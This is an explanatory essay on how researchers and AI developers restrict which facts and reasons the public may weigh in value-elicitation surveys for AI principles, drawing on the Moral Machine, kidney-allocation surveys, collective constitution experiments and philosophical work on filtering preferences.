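# How researchers limit the considerations people may weigh when the public is asked for AI principles

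## Where limits on considerations enter when the public is asked about values

Value elicitation means asking people what they value or judge right in order to guide a decision or a system. Companies and researchers now use opinion surveys, online votes and citizens' forums to find out which values people want artificial intelligence (AI) systems to follow. The organisers of any such procedure must decide beforehand which facts and reasons participants will be able to use.

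Suppose a hospital network uses an algorithm to allocate donated kidneys. Two patients match one kidney equally well, and the network surveys the public on which of them the algorithm should favour. Patient A is 34, has two small children and once served a prison sentence for burglary. Patient B is 61, with no dependents and no criminal record. The patients are of different races. The person drafting the survey can include all of these facts, only the ages, or anything in between. Someone who would pick A because of the children might switch to B on learning of the burglary. Someone else might think the burglary is none of the hospital's business and resent seeing it in the survey. Leaving a fact out is also a choice, so the drafter has to decide on each one before the survey begins.

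Real kidney exchanges, in which patients with willing but incompatible donors swap donors, raise the same problem. *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values* (Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues, 2020) reports that committees often set the priority weights in an opaque and ad hoc way, and presents a method for estimating them from survey answers instead.

A consideration is a fact or reason a respondent might weigh, such as a patient's age or a chatbot user's right to privacy. The admissible set consists of the considerations that a procedure allows to influence its result. Organisers can shrink that set with a pre-filter, which leaves considerations out of the question, the scenarios or the answer options before people respond. They can also screen, which means discarding or correcting answers after collecting them because of the considerations they rest on. For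 example, a hospital network applies a pre-filter if it never mentions race, and screens if it mentions race and then discards the answers of people who chose by it. If the network uses the pre-filter, nobody learns how many respondents would have used race, whereas if it screens, it has the answers and can publish them.

### From the question to the sponsor's desk

Organisers first fix the scope of the question. The network asks which patient its algorithm should favour, but not whether an algorithm should compare patients' lives at all, so a respondent with strong views on that cannot express them. Freedman and colleagues set a similar limit. They used people's judgments only to break ties between plans with the same number of transplants, because they had never asked anyone to weigh one patient against two.

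Researchers also choose which factors to show, how to word them, and what range each can take. Respondents are likely to react differently to "criminal record" than to "burglary, ten years ago." In surveys about AI, the factors may be abstract values. In *How Different Groups Prioritize Ethical Values for Responsible AI* (2022), Jakesch, Buçinca and colleagues gave respondents a list of twelve values, based largely on published ethics guidelines. They acknowledged that they had not explored which other values some groups might have wanted to include.

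Answer options can limit what people can express even when the question gives them all the facts. A forced-choice question makes respondents pick one of two outcomes, with no option to treat both alike. A respondent who thinks the two patients have equal claims, and that the network should toss a coin, can only pick at random or give up. The network will count the random pick as a preference.

Some organisers let participants write proposals and vote on one another's. The organisers usually write seed statements to start the process. Suppose the network's seed statements are "Younger patients should come first" and "Parents of small children should have priority". Participants will gather that they may consider personal traits, and a proposal about time on the waiting list may start to look off topic. Organisers partly intend this kind of guidance. In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang,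 Liao and colleagues (2024) had members of the US public help write a constitution for a chatbot (a list of principles for training it), and used seed statements to show what a proposal within scope looked like.

In moderation, organisers remove or rewrite participants' statements before others vote on them. If a participant writes "No kidneys for crooks", a moderator who deletes the statement as offensive also removes criminal record from the vote, unless somebody else raises it. A moderator who rewrites it as "A criminal record should lower a patient's priority" removes the insult and keeps the consideration. Moderation is partly a pre-filter and partly screening, because the participant who wrote the statement has already answered, but everyone else votes on a list that no longer includes it.

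After the vote, somebody has to choose a threshold for inclusion. The network might keep every statement with 60 percent support, or the ten most popular. The number chosen can determine whether a consideration is included, even though neither rule screens considerations by their content. If 58 percent of voters want dependents to count, dependents would be included at a threshold of 55 percent but not at 60. Freedman and colleagues kept the three kinds of attribute that respondents most often said a policy should use, which excluded dependents, the fourth most common.

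The sponsor usually makes the final decision. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, surveyed the public about its Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reports that after internal review the company adopted some of the resulting proposals, deferred others and set others aside "based on principle or feasibility". The reviewers weighed the public's preferences alongside the company's safety policy and risks that the survey could not reveal, such as mass manipulation.

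### Why some limit is unavoidable

An organiser cannot avoid choosing which considerations to include by listing them all, because a patient has endless attributes, such as a postcode, a religion, a favourite football team and a shirt colour. Even a short list can produce more comparisons than a person can reasonably judge. Each added factor with two possible values doubles the number of possible patients, and n possible patients form n(n − 1)/2 pairs. Three such factors therefore give 8 patients and 28 pairs. Freedman and colleagues had every respondent judge all 28, which took seven minutes on average. Six factors would give 64 patients and 2,016 pairs, which would take more than eight hours at the same pace.

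Researchers can reduce the burden on respondents with a conjoint experiment, a survey in which the options vary on several factors at once. They can then estimate each factor's influence from the choices without asking anyone to judge every pair. Respondents still have to read and weigh every factor they are shown, and a profile with thirty facts would be too much for most people. An open question ("What should count?") doesn't require a list of factors, but people name whatever comes to mind in the minute they spend on it, and a researcher has to sort the replies into categories.

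Every questionnaire leaves something out, but that does not justify leaving out a particular factor, such as race or criminal record. An organiser can drop shirt colour without explanation because hardly anyone would have used it, but needs to give a reason for dropping a factor that many respondents would have used.

### Five grounds for a limit

Organisers can offer five kinds of argument for limiting what people may consider. The arguments differ in who is qualified to make them and in what it would take to lift the limit.

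| Ground | How it might arise in the kidney survey | What would lift the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Law | A statute forbids hospitals to allocate organs by race | A new statute |
| Technical infeasibility | Respondents want kind people to go first, and hospital records contain nothing about kindness | New data or a different system |
| The respondent's limited attention | People stop reading after five or six facts about each patient | More time, or a better division of the task |
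| Factual error | A respondent passes over a patient whose skin cancer is in remission, in the belief that it is still fatal | Correct medical information |
| Moral wrongness | The network holds that nobody should lose a kidney over an old burglary | A change in the network's moral view |

Limited attention seems the least objectionable of the five reasons for limiting considerations, since citing it does not require judging any of them. But an organiser still needs another reason for choosing which considerations to cut. OpenAI showed its participants prompts and responses that it had selected, rather than asking them to read the entire Model Spec, and it listed among the study's limitations that this selection had shaped the feedback.

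A respondent who makes a factual error may still be weighing a reasonable consideration, such as a patient's prognosis. The milder remedy is to supply the facts. Freedman and colleagues recommend that whoever finally makes such judgments should have the chance to get expert advice, giving skin cancer in remission as an example. Discarding the answer is harsher, and it requires the organisers to know why the respondent chose as they did, which they can't tell from a choice between A and B alone.

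Excluding a consideration on moral grounds causes the most trouble, because the organisers are overruling respondents on the kind of question they set out to ask. One defence appeals to the respondents' own standards. Freedman and colleagues argue that people often show racial and gender biases they themselves reject, and that an algorithm trained on descriptions that include race might learn to use it. Leaving race out then brings the result closer to what people would want on reflection. This defence is weaker when people still endorse a prejudice after thinking about it, because the organisers then have to rely on their own view of what is right.

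In practice, the legal, technical and moral grounds for excluding a consideration overlap. A law against allocation by race rests on a moral judgment, though one that a legislature made and can revise. "Our records do not contain that" may be true, or the network may be able to collect the information but prefer not to. An organiser who gives a technical reason for a moral objection avoids an argument, but also prevents the public from responding to the objection.

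### Why developers ask, and what legitimacy requires

Company staff still write most of the principles that AI models learn from. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which describes the values and behaviour that the company Anthropic intends for its Claude models, credits several of those models as co-authors and thanks colleagues and external reviewers. Anthropic had earlier conceded, in a policy brief on its experiment with public input, *Collective Constitutional AI*, that a small number of developers set the values of AI models and that the public had little opportunity to contribute.

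Developers and researchers give several reasons for wanting to change this. OpenAI appeals to fairness, saying that no one person or institution should define ideal AI behaviour for everybody. Jakesch and colleagues warn that practitioners may build their own assumptions into a system without noticing, and Huang and colleagues point out that the people a system harms most are well placed to recognise the harm. OpenAI has also presented public feedback as a way to help keep humanity in control of how AI behaves. The Collective Intelligence Project, which ran the constitution experiment with Anthropic, called public input crucial for a technology that will affect how people work and communicate on a mass scale. This interest has continued, and in June Anthropic (2026) published the first results of a new survey series, with nearly 52,000 American respondents.

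Practical obstacles each push organisers towards limiting what the public is asked to consider. Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026) write in *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* that people can take part directly in only so many discussions, some topics would require technical training, and some policy choices depend on private information that companies and governments cannot readily share. They propose having AI agents interview people and then deliberate on their behalf.

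OpenAI names greater legitimacy as a key goal of its work with the public. The word has two senses that are easily confused. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010), the sociologist Max Weber used it descriptively, to mean that a regime's participants believe in it. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) similarly equates legitimacy with an audience's recognition that someone is exercising power rightfully. In the normative sense, a result is legitimate if those bound by it have reason to accept it, whether or not they do.

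In a dispute about limits, the normative sense of legitimacy is the one that matters, because an organiser can win acceptance by hiding the limit. If the hospital network quietly deleted every answer based on dependents and announced the rest as the public's verdict, patients who never heard of the deletion might be quite content, but the network would have given them a false reason to accept the result. The political theorist David Beetham takes a view between the two senses, that power is legitimate when it "can be justified in terms of" the beliefs of the people subject to it. The network also fails that test if its patients believe that a survey should count the answers it collects.

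People can also withhold acceptance for poor reasons. One participant interviewed for *AI and Collective Decisions* (2026) was happy with the process when a proposal passed and questioned its legitimacy when one failed. An organiser who judged legitimacy by such reactions would reach different conclusions about the same procedure depending on whether they asked the winners or the losers.

Legitimacy does not guarantee a good result either. *Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026) separates the legitimacy of a process from the quality of the norms it produces, because majorities have at times endorsed discriminatory norms. The philosopher John Rawls likewise thought that political institutions could be legitimate and still unjust. A limit on considerations can therefore improve the quality of the norms but reduce the legitimacy of the process, or the reverse. If the network excludes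 race, it may get a fairer rule for allocating kidneys but weaken its claim that the rule came from the public.

Researchers have taken four positions on how to limit the considerations that count when the public is asked about values. The first is to record people's preferences, including the ugly ones, and leave policymakers and ethicists to decide later which deserve any weight. The Moral Machine, an online experiment about whom a self-driving car should spare, took this approach. The second is to let experts exclude some considerations, on the view that certain reasons should have no influence however many people hold them. The third is to ask respondents which factors a decision ought to take into account and use only those. The fourth is to check the information and arguments that participants receive, then let them reach their own conclusions through discussion.

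## Collecting preferences first and judging them later

A hospital network that wanted to collect preferences first and judge them later would include the burglary and the patients' races in its kidney survey and publish all the results. Its transplant committee would then decide how much of them to use. In *The Moral Machine experiment*, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2018) took a similar approach to self-driving cars, asking millions of people whom a car should spare when it cannot save everyone. People favoured executives over homeless people and athletes over overweight people. The researchers reported both preferences and told policymakers that they need not follow either.

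### Why measure views that nobody should act on

*Crowdsourcing Moral Machines* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2020) argues that officials need to know what the public thinks, whether they plan to follow it or overrule it. The paper is responding to the complaint that ordinary people are too naive to consult about self-driving car crashes. Awad and colleagues agree that policy experts should settle the rules, not a referendum. But experts can use the public's preferences to decide when they disagree among themselves, and if they reject those preferences, they can expect friction and prepare a justification.

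Children are the obvious example. A German government commission had ruled out any distinction by personal features such as age, but users of the Moral Machine strongly favoured sparing the young. An official who sides with the commission will have to explain why, and will face a backlash when a car sacrifices a child. The backlash could also put people off using the cars. Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan point out in *The Moral Psychology of AI* that even the best moral program does no good if people refuse to adopt it, a problem they call the "Ethical Opt-Out". If self-driving cars prevent many deaths, a crash rule that scares off buyers could lead to more deaths than it prevents.

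Researchers can also report a preference, such as saving an executive over a homeless person, without endorsing it. Awad and colleagues say in the supplement to their 2018 article that they do not value any humans above others or suggest that cars should discriminate on these grounds.

People can't correct a bias they don't know about. A hospital network that never asks about race has little reason to check whether racial prejudice influences its own committee. In the Moral Machine data, people from countries with greater economic inequality treated rich and poor characters more unequally. The researchers could not have found this if they had excluded social status as improper.

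Finally, experts can be wrong or disagree about what to exclude. Bonnefon, one of the designers of the Moral Machine, sees nothing wrong with trusting well-informed specialists. But he thinks it unfortunate that German citizens had no chance to state their preferences, especially where the commission's specialists were divided (Paulo, Möck and Kirchmair, 2024, *The Use and Abuse of Moral Preferences*).

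### How the Moral Machine worked

A team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology launched the Moral Machine website in June 2016. Users see a self-driving car whose brakes have failed, and which will kill one group if it stays on course and another if it swerves. In one scenario, it can run over two elderly men and an elderly woman who are crossing against the signal, or swerve and kill its passengers, a man, a woman and a boy. Users click on the outcome they prefer, but they cannot tell the car to slow down or to pick at random. Awad and colleagues deliberately allowed only two outcomes so that nobody could avoid a difficult decision.

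The scenarios vary in nine factors. Six describe the characters: species (humans or pets), number, age, gender, fitness and social status. The other three describe the situation: whether sparing a group requires the car to swerve, whether the group is in the car or on the road, and whether the pedestrians are crossing legally. Each session has 13 scenarios, two for each of the six character factors and one that is entirely random. The software sets the three situational factors at random in every scenario. It can produce about 26 million different scenarios from 20 characters, with up to five on each side.

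No user could judge more than a tiny fraction of these, but in a conjoint experiment nobody has to. To estimate the influence of age, the researchers took the scenarios that set younger characters against older ones and counted how often users spared each side. They then subtracted one share from the other:

effect of age = share of younger groups spared − share of older groups spared

Because the software had set the other factors at random, the younger groups were in the car, or in its path, about as often as the older ones, so those circumstances cancel out. A few comparisons needed more care. Passengers cannot jaywalk, for instance, so Awad and colleagues compared passengers with pedestrians only in scenarios without crossing signals. Statisticians call the result of each comparison the average marginal component effect.

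The effect of age was 0.49. Users had to spare exactly one group, so this means they spared the younger group about 74.5 percent of the time and the older group about 25.5 percent. An effect of zero would mean an even split.

The analysis used 35.2 million of the almost 40 million decisions that 2.3 million people in 233 countries and territories had made. Only sparing humans over pets (0.58) and sparing more lives (0.51) had larger effects than age. Sparing pedestrians who cross legally and sparing people of higher status came next after age, at 0.35 each. The effects were weaker for sparing fit people (0.16), women (0.12) and pedestrians rather than passengers (0.10), and weakest for staying on course (0.06). Users also spared dogs more often than criminals. In Scientific American's *Survey Polls the World*, the transportation researcher Noah Goodall cites this as an example of an unethical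 choice.

Respondents' age, gender, income, education, politics and religion made little difference and never reversed the direction of a preference. Their country mattered more. The preference for the young, for example, was much weaker in a cluster of countries that includes Japan, Indonesia and Pakistan. The sample was not representative, since people found the site by themselves and about 70 percent were men. When the researchers reweighted their American respondents to match census data, only the preference for pedestrians changed much. But reweighting works only if, for example, the older women who visited the site think like older women in general.

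Awad and colleagues gave policymakers two messages that are hard to reconcile. They wrote that policymakers should be "if not responsive, at least cognizant" of public preferences, but should not treat the data as the final word. They hoped that governments would hold their own inclusive consultations, and in 2020 they added that the responses alone were not enough to guide the programming of cars. However, in the 2018 article they also offered the three strongest preferences as building blocks for machine ethics and looked forward to machines that "unerringly follow these moral preferences", which a reader could fairly take as an endorsement. One of the researchers, Azim Shariff, was blunter when a journalist asked about the prejudices in the data for *A Study on Driverless-Car Ethics Offers a Troubling Look Into Our Values*, and took them as a sign that "we shouldn't leave decisions completely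 in the hands of the demos".

### Who chose the nine factors

Users of the Moral Machine could act on some prejudices but not on others. The 20 characters include a homeless person, a criminal, a pregnant woman, and male and female executives, doctors and athletes, but none has a stated ethnicity, nationality or religion. The best-known attempt to collect preferences first therefore also excluded some considerations in advance. Nobody can tell from the data how many users would have saved a compatriot before a foreigner, or a member of their own faith before anyone else.

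The published accounts only partly explain how the researchers chose their list. The 2018 article mentions earlier surveys that had tested one or two preferences at a time, such as many lives against few or young against old, and presents the Moral Machine as a way to test them together. *A Study on Driverless-Car Ethics* reports that Iyad Rahwan, who proposed the project, kept notes from a planning meeting in November 2015, which include the number of people on the road, the number in the car, and the "odds of dying". The experiment left out the odds and treated every death as certain. In *Inside the Moral Machine*, Awad and Dsouza recall spending a month on design concepts before settling on a survey modelled on personality quizzes and "engineered to encourage sharing".

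Neither the article nor Awad and Dsouza's account states a rule for what to include, or a reason for including homelessness and leaving out ethnicity. One possible reason is that a viral quiz asking people to choose between races would have been offensive and could have caused harm, even if the researchers said they didn't endorse the answers. But that is a moral reason, and it could also apply to homelessness and body size. The team judged some considerations in advance and left others for policymakers to judge later, and readers cannot examine its reasons for drawing the line where it did.

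The researchers also chose which groups to set against each other, and this affected the size of the effects they measured. In the main data, the gender scenarios always set men against women, and the species scenarios always set humans against pets. Awad and colleagues later added a few scenarios with similar groups on both sides, such as men against men, but kept them out of the main results. Gender cannot influence a choice between two groups of men, so including these scenarios would reduce its measured effect. The researchers expected that giving them equal weight would halve five of the effects, including those of species and age, and increase the effect of crossing legally. Species would then fall from 0.58 to 0.29 and age from 0.49 to about 0.25, both below crossing legally, which was at 0.35 even before any increase. The researchers considered such a comparison unfair to the five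 factors. Even so, species and age, two of the three "building blocks", rank at the top partly because of the pairings the researchers chose.

### The missing answer

Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, suspected that users had favoured women, children and executives partly because they could not say that sex, age and status should not count. They asked 2,352 people in the United States and the United Kingdom eight questions, one per factor, and randomly assigned each person to one of two versions. In the forced-choice version, respondents had to say, for example, whether programmers should make cars kill elderly people to save children or the reverse. The other version added a third answer, to treat the lives of children and elderly people equally.

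The forced-choice version produced much the same pattern of answers as the Moral Machine. Of the people who answered it, 96.1 percent saved children over elderly people and 87.7 percent saved women over men. When people could also choose to treat both groups equally, 77.3 percent did so for children and elderly people, and 97.9 percent did so for men and women. Equal treatment was the most common answer to every question except the one about saving more lives. In a further study of 993 Americans, 89.9 percent preferred having a car on the road that considers only features of the situation, such as the number of people at risk, to having one that also considers personal features.

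Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, in *Reply to: Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles* (2020), objected to the wording. They argued that the third answer sounds more attractive because, unlike the first two, it doesn't mention killing, and that a respondent might even suppose nobody dies. The third answer could just as accurately say that the car should "indiscriminately kill children and elderly people". The reply draws on Bigman and Gray's own second study, in which 843 Americans could choose a car that decides whom to save and whom to kill without considering personal features. With this wording, support for equal treatment was 16 to 27 percentage points lower on half of the questions. For age, it was 61.1 percent instead of 77.3.

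Wording may not explain the whole difference, because the respondents also differed. Bigman and Gray used quasi-representative samples from two countries in the first study and recruited Americans from an online task marketplace in the second. Even if wording explains all of it, most people still wanted the car to ignore age, and 92.6 percent wanted it to ignore gender.

Awad and colleagues also published new data from the Moral Machine. After 13 scenarios, users who agreed to help the researchers understand their decisions could adjust nine sliders, one for each factor. The age slider ran from a baby to an elderly person, and users could set it in the middle to show that both should count the same. The researchers analysed the sliders of 585,531 users and reported a clear gap between choices and stated views only for social status. People had spared executives over homeless people in the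 scenarios but set the slider to treat them equally.

The two teams' results have more in common than the exchange suggests:

| Factor | Effect in the Moral Machine | Share who wanted the car to ignore it (Bigman and Gray, second study) | Was the middle the most common slider position? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of lives | 0.51 | 17.9% | No |
| Age | 0.49 | 61.1% | No |
| Crossing legally | 0.35 | At most 46.9% | No |
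| Social status | 0.35 | 84.7% | Yes |
| Fitness | 0.16 | 88.8% | Yes |
| Gender | 0.12 | 92.6% | Yes |

With both methods, most people were willing to let cars consider how many lives were at stake and whether someone was breaking the law, but wanted cars to disregard status, fitness and gender; the main disagreement was about age.

The sliders are weak evidence on age because the site set their starting positions based on the user's earlier choices, not in the middle. Someone who had just saved several children found the age slider near the baby and had to drag it away to say that age should not matter. Paulo, Möck and Kirchmair suspect that people were reluctant to contradict their earlier choices, but note that many users did move the age slider part of the way towards the middle.

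In their reply, Awad and colleagues stress that more than 99 percent of users moved a slider, but this counts anyone who moved at least one of the nine. The number who moved a particular slider ranged from 190,862 to 581,496, so about two-thirds of users left the least-used slider where the site had put it. Awad and colleagues also analyzed only the users who had moved the slider in question and found similar results. That is a better test, but a user can move a slider and still leave it close to where it started.

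For social status, the same flaw makes the evidence stronger, because the starting positions reflected users' preference for executives and users overrode them. This is also the best example of what unscreened collection can achieve. The researchers found a bias, then found that the people who had it did not want cars to act on it. An official who saw only the scenario results would have concluded that the public wanted cars to favour the rich.

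Awad and colleagues also argued, without relying on the sliders, that users who thought age should not count could have ignored it in the scenarios, and that if millions had done so, the effect of age would have disappeared. In fact it would have disappeared only if nearly everyone had ignored age. Suppose 49 percent of users always save the younger group, and 51 percent ignore age and decide by something else. The second group will save the younger characters half the time by chance. Overall, the younger characters are saved 74.5 percent of the time and the older ones 25.5 percent, a difference of 0.49, which is the Moral Machine's figure for age. That figure is therefore compatible with a majority who want the car to ignore age.

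### What treating people equally would involve

In Bigman and Gray's first study, 39.7 percent of respondents chose equal treatment when the question was about saving more lives. A car that treats everyone equally must still hit someone. These respondents may have pictured a coin toss, a car that brakes and stays in its lane, or a crash in which nobody dies. If they meant a coin toss, they were asking for a car that kills the larger group half the time, yet almost nobody in the study said that a car should save fewer people.

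Paulo, Kirchmair and Bigman (2025), in *Impartiality Preferences in Sacrificial Moral Dilemmas Involving Autonomous Vehicles*, replace equality with impartiality. They follow the philosopher Bernard Gert, for whom a choice is impartial if a certain kind of consideration does not influence it. Impartiality about gender rules out deciding by gender but doesn't settle what the car should do instead, so programmers have to add a rule. The car could always stay on course, choose at random, or alternate between the two kinds of victim. All three rules ignore gender, but they do not treat people alike in every sense. If the car always stays on course, the person in its path has no chance of being spared, whereas a random choice gives both people the same chance.

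The researchers tested these rules on 102 people, each of whom judged nine dilemmas. The third answer now specified exactly what the car would do, including whom it would kill. Respondents chose the impartial answer 76 percent of the time when it meant staying on course, 67 percent when it meant a random choice, and 61 percent when it meant alternating. They chose it in 90 percent of the gender dilemmas and 74 percent of those between a doctor and a homeless person, but in only 41 percent of those between a child and an elderly person, where most respondents wanted to save the child.

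That sample is small, but the result deserves attention because one of the researchers was Bigman, whose earlier work had found a majority for ignoring age. Across the three studies that offered a third answer, support for ignoring age was 77, 61 and 41 percent, while support for ignoring gender was never below about 90 percent. A policymaker can be fairly confident that people do not want cars to choose by gender, even though the forced-choice data show a preference for saving women. Nobody has yet established what the majority wants on age, and more forced-choice data from the original website would not help.

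### Objections to the questions and to the answers

Adding a third answer would not satisfy the philosopher Abby Everett Jaques, who argues in *Why the moral machine is a monster* that the researchers encouraged the bias they recorded. People who must choose between a fit man and a large woman, knowing almost nothing else about them, will look for any difference they can use. By presenting body size as one of the few facts available, the researchers suggest that it is relevant. On this view, the Moral Machine is not neutral, even though its users brought their own prejudices.

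Bigman and Gray's results support part of this. They named gender as openly as the Moral Machine did, but 97.9 percent of respondents declined to use it when given an answer that let them. So mentioning a feature does not by itself make people rely on it. The problem arises when a survey mentions a feature and gives people no way to reject it. A survey can fix this by adding that option, without hiding the feature.

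Jaques's deeper objection is that an algorithm is a policy, whereas each scenario covers a single crash. Someone might swerve to save a baby, killing an elderly person, and think nothing more of it. If every car follows that rule, children can run around a supermarket car park safely while elderly people risk their lives by going shopping. A rule that sacrifices jaywalkers amounts to the death penalty for a minor offence. Jaques wants people to ask what kind of world a rule would create, which might lead them to prefer guardrails and better crossings to any ranking of victims.

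When Paulo, Kirchmair and Bigman asked about policy, specifically how programmers should set up self-driving cars in general, most respondents still favoured the child. But the question did not describe what would happen to elderly people over millions of journeys, so these studies did not test Jaques's prediction that people would answer differently if they saw the whole pattern.

The moral philosopher John Harris rejects the Moral Machine entirely. In passages that Paulo, Möck and Kirchmair quote, he calls it "useless" and compares it to finding out whether the world is flat by asking people which answer they would prefer. Harris argues that public morality develops slowly through history, literature, culture and experience, while the Moral Machine collects thoughtless answers from people who might as well be playing a computer game. He adds that the researchers ignored the law. English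 courts convicted shipwrecked sailors who had killed a cabin boy to survive, and approved an operation that would kill one conjoined twin to save the other only after long legal argument. Harris thinks a society that takes such care over two lives should not use a website to settle thousands of deaths in advance.

The comparison with the flat earth is not decisive, because the researchers mostly claimed that officials should know what the majority thinks, not that a majority makes a rule right. Someone planning an astronomy course would likewise want to know how many students believe the earth is flat. As for the law, Paulo, Möck and Kirchmair reply that legislatures can change it and may consult public preferences when they do. They also doubt that philosophers' own intuitions are a better guide, since researchers have found no level of philosophical expertise that makes people less sensitive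 to the order and framing of moral questions.

Harris's complaint about thoughtless answers is harder to dismiss, because it applies even if the data are meant only to describe what people prefer. Awad and colleagues acknowledge that people may have only "fragmented, inconsistent preferences" about these crashes, which different methods bring out in different ways. The figures for age are consistent with this. If people have not made up their minds, an official who reads the results learns how the public responds to a particular question rather than what it thinks.

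Even Harris's critics accept that somebody must eventually reject some answers. Paulo, Möck and Kirchmair write that if a majority wanted cars to kill a specific minority first, "we need to be able to dismiss their preferences somehow". Awad and colleagues leave that task to policy experts but do not say what standard the experts should use. Philosophers at Oxford have tried to fill this gap with a method for screening such answers. Without an agreed standard, officials can cite the public preferences they share and dismiss the rest as prejudice.

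## Letting experts exclude some considerations

Experts who overrule a popular preference need a better reason than their own distaste for it. Utilitarian philosophers looked for such a reason long before anyone surveyed the public about self-driving cars. A utilitarian judges a policy by adding up how well it satisfies everyone's preferences, and some people have vile preferences. Bernard Williams, a critic of utilitarianism, imagined a majority so prejudiced that the mere presence of a small minority upsets them. A government that adds up preferences this way might have to expel the minority.

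The utilitarian R. M. Hare replied that no real hatred is strong enough to outweigh the suffering it would cause. But as Chang (2000) argues in *A Liberal Theory of Social Welfare*, even weak hatred can outweigh that suffering if enough people share it. If expulsion takes 1,000 units of satisfaction from each member of the minority and gives one unit to each member of the majority, it raises total satisfaction once the majority outnumbers the minority by more than 1,000 to one. A utilitarian who finds that intolerable has to leave some preferences out of the sum.

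### What Harsanyi, Dworkin and Goodin would leave out

The economist John Harsanyi starts from the principle that only a person's own preferences can determine what is good for that person. But in *Morality and the theory of rational behaviour* (Harsanyi, 1977), before adding up people's preferences, he replaces the ones they show with the ones they would have if they knew the relevant facts, reasoned carefully and were in a fit state to choose. In the kidney survey, this would correct the respondent who passes over a patient because they believe skin cancer in remission is still fatal.

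Harsanyi then excludes sadism, envy, resentment and malice, even if they survive that correction. He argues that we have duties to other people because of a general goodwill and sympathy towards them. Goodwill towards one person cannot oblige anyone to help that person hurt somebody else out of spite, so spite should not count when we work out what is good for society. A spiteful person still belongs to the moral community, but "not with his whole personality".

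This argument supports only a narrow exclusion. It would remove the answer of someone who ranks the burglar last because they enjoy the thought of a burglar dying, but not the answer of someone who sincerely believes burglars deserve less. Researchers would have trouble telling the two apart, because both give the same ranking and, if asked for their reasons, both are likely to say that burglars deserve less. Harsanyi knew he had no general test for which interests are legitimate, and thought finding one would be a major advance for utilitarianism.

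Ronald Dworkin made a different distinction in *Taking Rights Seriously* (1977), which Chang quotes at length. He separated personal preferences, which are about what we get ourselves, from external preferences, which are about what other people get. A white applicant might favour a segregated law school because it improves his own chances, which is a personal preference, or because he despises black people, which is an external one. Dworkin thought that utilitarianism appeals to us because it gives everyone's preferences equal weight. But if external preferences count, a person's prospects depend partly on how much other people like or respect them, so the weighting is no longer equal, which he called a form of double counting.

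Suppose patients A and B want the same kidney. Ten bystanders, who do not need a kidney, want A to have it because they dislike B's race. The patients tie at one each if only personal preferences count, but A wins eleven to one if the bystanders' preferences count too, even though B needs the kidney just as much.

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart objected that leaving out the bystanders would be undercounting, since each has one preference, which the network would otherwise count once. Chang agrees that including these preferences looks like double counting only to someone who has already decided that they should not count. Dworkin later explained that he had meant the phrase "to summarize the argument, not to make it". He then argued that a utilitarian, who believes that everyone's preferences count equally, must regard as false the Nazi's theory that the preferences of Jews should count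 for less, and so cannot treat it as just another preference to satisfy. Chang replies that there is no contradiction in counting a preference you think mistaken, though it is awkward to make some people worse off for its sake. He adds that Dworkin's reasoning would also exclude the political preferences of people who follow egalitarian theories such as John Rawls's.

If organisers applied Dworkin's exclusion of external preferences to surveys about values, they would have almost no answers left. Few respondents to the kidney survey need a kidney, and few users of the Moral Machine expected to be in the crash. Nearly all their answers are about what should happen to strangers, including the answer that a car should save five people rather than one. The lawyer C. Edwin Baker suggested dropping only the external preferences that deny people's equal worth, which would leave most answers in place.

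Organisers can also avoid the problem by treating answers as evidence about what is right, rather than as preferences to satisfy. They would then drop a racist answer because prejudice is poor evidence, and keep a stranger's view that five deaths are worse than one.

*Laundering preferences* (Goodin, 1986) distinguishes output filters, which block certain policies however many people want them, from input filters, which exclude certain preferences from consideration. A constitutional right is an output filter. Goodin prefers input filters because a government that weighs some citizens' wish to humiliate others has already insulted those others, even if a court later blocks the policy.

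Goodin offers five grounds for refusing to count a preference. A person's choice may not reflect what they want, because they lacked information or because of how someone framed the question. People may agree to give up their meddlesome wishes if everyone else does the same. A person may wish they did not have the preference, like a respondent who is ashamed of a racial bias. The preference may conflict with what their other preferences imply, as when a driver with long-term plans refuses to wear a seat belt. Finally, the reason for adding up preferences at all may rule some out, and here he relies on Harsanyi's argument from sympathy.

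The first four grounds appeal to the person's own preferences or agreements. They give an organiser little reason to discard the answer of a contented racist who has made no such agreement, so the organiser would have to rely on the fifth. Goodin concedes that policymakers may sometimes have to go further and appeal to ideals that do not come from anyone's preferences.

In practice, he would only stop legislators from making racist arguments in the chamber, and would still let them vote as they liked. He admits that this would be "little more than a polite fiction", but defends it by arguing that people's dignity depends heavily on symbols. He also expects people to censor themselves when they decide together. Anthropologists who studied Thai village meetings found that villagers often voted differently from how they had said they would, and that they gave more weight to the community's interests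 as the discussion went on.

### The German rule on personal features

In 2016, Germany's transport minister appointed 14 people to write ethical guidelines for self-driving cars. A former constitutional judge chaired the group, whose members included philosophers, lawyers, a Catholic bishop, a consumer advocate, and executives from Daimler and Volkswagen. The group, called the Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017), produced 20 rules. The ninth strictly prohibits "any distinction based on personal features (age, gender, physical or mental constitution)" in unavoidable accidents. According to Bird & Bird's *German Government to adopt ethical rules for automated driving*, the federal government adopted a plan to implement the rules in August 2017.

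The rule applies to cars, not surveys, so in Goodin's terms it is an output filter. But anyone who asks Germans how to program cars for a crash has no use for answers about age, so the rule also works as a pre-filter. The commission held expert hearings and took test drives, but its account of its work mentions no survey of the public.

Christoph Lütge, a member of the commission, explained the rule in an interview for the Technical University of Munich's *World's first ethical guidelines for automated driving*. Because human dignity is inviolable, he said, nobody may program a car to follow an instruction such as "If in doubt, hit the man with the walking frame". The interviewer suggested that most drivers would probably do just that. Lütge replied that a driver is a human being who can make a moral choice, whereas a programmer decides how a system will handle future cases.

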